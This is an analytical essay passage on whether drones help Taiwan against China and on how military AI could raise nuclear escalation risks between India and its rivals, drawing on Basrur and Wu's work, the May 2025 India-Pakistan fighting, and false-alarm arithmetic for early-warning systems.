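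Sam Roggeveen, director of the Lowy Institute's international security programme, rejected the idea that drones would give Taiwan an asymmetric edge over China at a conference in Taipei on 9 September 2026. He argued that both sides can use drones and that there is little reason to expect China to do worse in a drone arms race (Focus Taiwan, *Drones unlikely to offer Taiwan asymmetric edge over China*, 2026). He also thinks drones would not cancel China's advantages over the United States, which include being close to the battlefield and having more bases there.

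Some evidence supports his doubts. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 1, 2026* (2026) acknowledges that drones and drone-guided artillery have prevented large mechanised offensives in Ukraine, but concludes that drone-guided artillery would probably not be enough to stop Chinese armoured forces in Taiwan. Cheap drones also work well for a strong attacker. During the 2026 war in the Middle East, Iran launched around 4,700 drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles at Gulf countries, and the defenders used up interceptor missiles costing millions of dollars each. Analysts quoted in Lin's *Cheap drones, costly defenses* warn that China could do the same to Taiwan on a larger scale.

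It matters less that both sides have drones than which side has to expose large, expensive things that it can't quickly replace. Russia had plenty of drones and still lost ships. China would be more exposed in a landing, because it would have to bring an army across at least 130 kilometres of water, while Taiwan would be more exposed in a long bombardment, because of its power stations and limited stock of interceptors. Drones probably make a landing harder, and China might respond by choosing something other than a landing. Roggeveen is more likely to be right about the overall balance, since China can make far more drones than Taiwan.

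Two other speakers in Taipei accepted that Taiwan can't match Chinese production but drew more hopeful conclusions. Timothy Walton of the Hudson Institute wants Taiwan to concentrate on drones that solve particular problems, especially by disrupting the steps by which Chinese forces find and strike a target. Yau Hon-min of Taiwan's National Defense University said that "buying and making drones are not enough" and that Taiwan must also be able to repair, replace and improve them once a war has started. He compared this task to that of Fabius Maximus, the Roman general who wore Hannibal down by avoiding decisive battles. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, likewise find that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defence, but only if it buys them cheaply, keeps production going and changes its doctrine.

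Yau's point is close to Wu's worry about robots running out, but Yau's remedy is factories and repair shops rather than infantry. A factory can be bombed or cut off from its suppliers, and it may need months to replace a week's losses, whereas trained infantry are available on the day the drones stop flying.

In the abstract of *Taiwan's Asymmetrical Defense*, an article for the Journal of Strategic Security, Wu (2023) argues that Taiwan has no better choice than an asymmetrical strategy, one that avoids matching China weapon for weapon. With its own arms industry and American supplies, Taiwan has built up considerable means of sea denial (stopping an enemy from using the sea without controlling it oneself). Wu also sees weaknesses that China could exploit, and he wants Taiwan to improve its asymmetrical forces and deny China its alternatives. The abstract mentions neither AI nor unmanned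 systems.

Drones would fit easily into such a strategy, but that does not make Wu a supporter of the "hellscape" plan or any other drone plan. His concern with China's alternatives is closer to the sceptics' position, because a defence that only stops landings leaves China free to try something else. He also rules out a people's war, in which the population would resist an occupier with whatever weapons it had. An army falls back on that kind of fighting when its machines are gone, so if Wu is right, Taiwan has more reason to worry about running out of machines.

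## AI and nuclear escalation in India's rivalries

Wu has written about AI and nuclear weapons only with Rajesh Basrur, and only about India, which has disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan. Their article for the Lowy Institute, subtitled "a tech leap risks a nuclear chasm", mentions a government announcement from August 2022, so it came out that month or later. They argue that India is acquiring new technology for conventional war while neglecting its possible effects on nuclear stability. They discuss cyber-attacks at greater length than AI, which in their view could make the same crises move faster.

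In the longer 2023 article, *India's conventional strategy in a nuclear environment*, Basrur and Wu think fighting between India and its nuclear rivals has been so restricted that they prefer to call it "marginal conflict" rather than "limited war". The Kargil conflict of 1999 passed a common threshold for war, 1,000 combat deaths, but they call that number arbitrary. If they are right, India's leaders are unlikely to choose a large war, and one is more likely to start as a small clash that spreads through technology shared by conventional and nuclear forces.

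### India's military AI programme

Joshi (2026), in *AI in Modern Warfare*, traces the programme to a February 2018 task force. A year later the government created two bodies. The defence minister chairs the Defence AI Council, which gives guidance, and the senior civil servant for defence production chairs the Defence AI Project Agency, which brings AI into defence organisations. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022), state-owned defence companies had 70 AI projects by August 2022 and had completed 40. The government had earmarked one billion rupees a year (then roughly 13 million dollars) for the armed forces' AI projects. This is very little for one of the world's largest militaries, so many of the projects were probably small.

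Basrur and Wu's list of what India was developing comes from a July 2022 government release and includes unmanned systems, surveillance, command and control, and lethal autonomous weapons. None of these is a nuclear launch system, but conventional and nuclear forces are most likely to share equipment for surveillance and command.

The programme has grown since. In October 2024 the armed forces adopted a framework that requires military AI to be reliable, transparent and resistant to attempts to fool it, which addresses some of Basrur and Wu's concerns. Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Indian start-ups were in talks with the defence ministry in April 2026 about a military AI centre worth three billion rupees. According to Joshi, India is still well behind China, with about 38,000 AI processors to China's hundreds of thousands.

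### How AI could make a crisis worse

Basrur and Wu describe three dangers, the simplest of which is error. Military AI is at an early stage and somewhat unreliable, so it could report an attack that isn't happening or respond wrongly to a perceived threat.

They also worry that if cyber-attacks and AI-driven attacks come faster than people can deal with them, commanders will rely more on algorithms to respond. Once one program's output becomes another's input, a problem in a civilian network could reach conventional forces and then nuclear ones before anybody has checked it. Imagine that hackers black out part of northern India and several radars lose power. Air-defence software classifies the radar outage as preparation for an air raid and recommends a higher alert. Officers at the nuclear command see the alert and the outage, and start getting weapons ready. Each step is reasonable given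 the one before, but nobody has checked why the radars went down.

Finally, a third party could use AI to turn India and a rival against each other. The 2022 article describes this risk only in general terms. *The Challenge of Nuclear Modernization*, a later paper Basrur wrote alone, gives examples from Mark Fitzpatrick: faked audio and video, corrupted training data, and inputs designed to mislead an AI system.

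None of this needs much AI, since hackers can black out a grid and people can forge a recording with older tools. AI mostly adds speed and volume, and the chain of automated responses also requires somebody to connect the systems. Basrur and Wu give no example of an Indian AI system connected to nuclear forces, so the chain is best read as a warning about what India might build.

Their argument is strongest on command and control systems that conventional and nuclear forces share. Suppose Pakistan jams an Indian satellite to stop it from guiding air strikes. If the satellite also carries orders to India's nuclear forces, officials in Delhi cannot tell whether Pakistan is defending its airfields or trying to prevent nuclear retaliation. Pakistan may not even know that the satellite has a nuclear role. Acton (2019), in *The Weapons Making Nuclear War More Likely*, argues that this blurring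 of nuclear and conventional weapons increases the danger of nuclear war. Basrur notes that India's satellites serve both purposes.

Missiles pose the same problem. India's BrahMos cruise missile is officially conventional, but Basrur says it can carry a nuclear warhead. In March 2022 India accidentally launched one, which crashed harmlessly in Pakistan. Nobody watching it on radar could have known what it carried. AI had no known part in the accident, but software that had to classify the missile within seconds could not have identified its payload either.

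### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate warning system can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. A hypothetical system that monitors 10,000 harmless events a month, such as training flights and rocket tests, and misclassifies 0.1 per cent of them as attacks would raise 10 false alarms a month, or 1,200 in ten years. If it also detected one real attack in that time, only one of its 1,201 alarms would be correct. An officer who dismissed every alarm without checking would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time but would miss the real attack.

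Making the system ten times better would still leave 120 false alarms in ten years. Adding a second system would help far more. If the second system also mistakes 0.1 per cent of harmless events for attacks, and its mistakes are independent of the first system's, both will mistake the same harmless event for an attack only once in a million events. There are 1.2 million harmless events in ten years, so both systems would raise a false alarm about once, and an alarm that both confirmed would be real nearly half the time.

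Independent checks are hard to get, though, because two AI programs that learned from the same data or use the same radar will tend to make the same mistakes. The risk also rises in a crisis, when both sides fly and move more and officers are readier to believe an alarm. False warnings and short decision times are more dangerous together than either is alone, because checking an alarm takes time and a missile fired between neighbours may arrive in minutes.

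### No First Use and cyber-attacks

In the 2022 article, Basrur and Wu also write that "the time may be appropriate" for India to reconsider its No First Use policy in light of severe cyber threats. Under this policy, India pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, with an exception added in 2003 for biological and chemical attacks. Indian authorities said that China had made at least three cyber-attacks on the electricity grid since December 2021, all unsuccessful, and Basrur and Wu ask how India might respond to a devastating one. They don't say what should replace the pledge.

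An exception might deter an attack on the grid that could kill a great many people. But a nuclear threat needs a target, and Basrur and Wu themselves say that cyber-attacks are hard to attribute. Investigators may need weeks to identify the attacker, and may get it wrong. A third party that wanted a war between India and China would have a reason to black out Delhi and plant evidence pointing to China. The threat is also hard to believe, since carrying it out against China would mean accepting nuclear retaliation over a power cut. If China or Pakistan did believe it, they would have more reason to fear an Indian first strike during a crisis and to act before it came.

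No First Use also protects against the false alarms that worry Basrur and Wu, because a government that has promised to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation has less reason to act on a warning alone. For these reasons, an exception for cyber-attacks would probably add more danger than it removed. India could threaten to answer such attacks with conventional weapons or cyber-attacks of its own, and could separate its nuclear communications from the civilian grid.

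The pledge already faces other pressure. The Arms Control Association's *Twenty-Five Years of Overt Nuclear India* reports that several former commanders of India's nuclear forces want a more ambiguous doctrine, which would allow rapid or pre-emptive strikes if an enemy seemed about to use nuclear weapons. A cyber exception would give these commanders a precedent. Basrur's later paper recommends a minimalist nuclear strategy and does not repeat the suggestion.

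### The fighting of May 2025

In April 2025 terrorists killed 26 civilians in an attack for which India blamed Pakistan. India launched strikes on 7 May in a campaign it called Operation Sindoor, and the two countries then fought for 88 hours. *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026) describes missile strikes deep inside Pakistan, air battles, drone attacks and heavy jamming. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* warns of disinformation and severe gaps in the public record of the conflict.

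Pakistan sent so many drones that India struggled to decide which air defences to use against them. The Press Information Bureau says India's defences neutralised these attacks effectively, while Lalwani and colleagues report gaps in training. Many of India's own drones used open radio frequencies, which left them vulnerable to jamming.

India used AI mainly to find targets and keep track of the battle. In Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), a senior officer says that AI helped with threat assessment, intelligence analysis and reviews of the previous three hours. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* reports that Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who then ran the army's information systems, said AI had shortened the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, with a "human in the loop".

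The Indian army puts the accuracy of its targeting system at 94 per cent. The Tribune's *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor* links this to 26 years of data that helped reveal the Pakistani army's movements, but Business Today describes 26 years of weather data, so it isn't clear what the software was trained on. Even if the figure is right, it comes from a war with many real targets, so it is a poor guide to how well such software would warn of a rare attack.

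No public evidence shows that AI gave a false warning of nuclear attack or set off a chain of automated responses. If anything, India's systems were too poorly connected for such a chain. Lalwani and colleagues think India's decisions may have been slow because its networks didn't work together and people had to combine data by hand. India has concluded that it needs AI to combine the data, as well as shared feeds across air, land and sea. That would create some of the connections that worried Basrur and Wu, although India could still keep its nuclear systems separate.

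The danger from third parties fits the fighting better. A senior Indian general said Pakistan was getting "live inputs" from China during the fighting, and several cyber-attacks on Indian systems came from China. False stories also spread. Indian media reported that a Pakistani port had been destroyed, but journalists later toured it, according to Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026). But there is no sign that AI was essential to any of this, and China was helping an ally win, not provoking a war between two other states.

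People ended the fighting, which had intensified sharply late on 9 May. The United States and others, fearing rapid escalation, pressed for a ceasefire, and both sides accepted one on 10 May. It broke down within hours but then held, as NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* recounts. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) explains such endings by "mutual confidence", meaning that each side trusts the other not to force it into a humiliating defeat or a nuclear exchange, because both fear nuclear war. Faster software doesn't create that trust, and a convincing fake could damage it.

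The May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan was only partly a "marginal conflict". It was short and neither army invaded, but India hit targets in Punjab, Pakistan's political heartland, and NBR notes that the limits on the fighting were no longer geographic. Many Indian strategists have concluded that there is more room for conventional war than they had thought. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* advises scepticism about either side's claim to have controlled the escalation, since much of the fighting looked improvised.

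The May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan ended without nuclear use, but one crisis is very weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. A crisis like this would most likely end without nuclear use whether its chance of turning nuclear was one in ten or one in a hundred. The outcome hardly helps to tell these apart, and the difference is enormous for two countries that keep having crises.

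### When the warning is correct

Phua identifies a danger that exists even when the software is right. Software can detect unusual movements in seconds, but leaders still need time to work out whether they are looking at an exercise, a threat or the start of a war. Taking precautions requires less confidence than reaching a judgement, so leaders tend to do it first, and the other side may read the precautions as preparations for an attack.

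Suppose Indian software correctly reports that Pakistani missile launchers have left their barracks, and India moves its own launchers as a precaution. Pakistan's software correctly reports that, and Pakistan moves more. Both governments now have more reason to be afraid, even though neither system has made a mistake. Basrur and Wu's worry about unreliable technology would fade as the technology improved, but Phua's might grow.

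Phua suggests asking four questions before acting on an AI-enabled warning: whether others can see the response, whether leaders can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their options before they understand what is happening. By this test, India should wake its staff and call in more analysts before it moves a launcher. The advice is sensible and easy to follow now, but it will get harder to follow because rivals with better sensors will notice more of the steps they used to miss.

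Phua also recalls two false alarms. Soviet systems indicated a possible missile attack in 1983, and Russian leaders had to decide in 1995 whether a rocket launched from Norway was a threat. Neither warning led to a counterattack. Phua says these cases show that time to reassess can matter a great deal, but they don't show what AI will do.

### Whether AI could reduce the danger

Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks AI in early-warning systems could help prevent nuclear escalation if governments understand the risks better. The probability of false alarms supports this view, because it makes an independent check on a warning very valuable, and AI could make that check faster. Basrur also lists benefits of AI, including better use of satellite data and help with verifying arms-control agreements. Phua accepts that faster warning can strengthen deterrence and that delay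 is sometimes the greater risk.

India may already have benefited from military AI. In February 2026, the head of its Strategic Forces Command, which manages the nuclear arsenal, said the army had used AI prediction to counter a Chinese attempt to overwhelm Indian positions at Yangtse, on the disputed border, in December 2022. Joshi, who reports this, adds that people had previously credited a warning from the United States. If the army's account is right, AI helped defenders hold their ground in a clash that stayed small.

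Whether AI shortens the time for decisions depends on how leaders use the minutes it saves. If software detects a launch three minutes sooner, leaders have three more minutes to check the warning. But if they respond three minutes sooner, they gain no time, and the other side has three fewer minutes to explain itself. Nachiappan, in *India's National Security Strategy*, expects both faster analysis and shorter timelines. Militaries habitually favour the quicker response. The Indian army, for example, has praised a shorter kill chain.

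Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches is the most widely shared safeguard. ThePrint's *India should declare that AI will not be used to autonomously launch nuclear weapons* proposes that India promise this publicly. India should, since it would lose little by doing so, but the promise would cover only the last step. A prime minister with five minutes to respond to a software warning of an incoming attack still controls the decision, but has little means of knowing whether the warning is right. Basrur and Wu are largely concerned with what machines will lead people to believe, so their concern is compatible with the view in the title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

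Basrur writes that India and its rivals have kept nuclear weapons disassembled, which leaves more time between a crisis and a launch to discover a false alarm. This delay has been India's best protection so far, but it may be shrinking. In the Centre on Asia and Globalisation's *China-India Brief #268* (2026), he reports that India has about 190 warheads and is apparently starting to deploy some of them. He also worries that, with missile submarines, a cyber-attack or an equipment failure could disrupt the chain of command and lead to an unintended launch.
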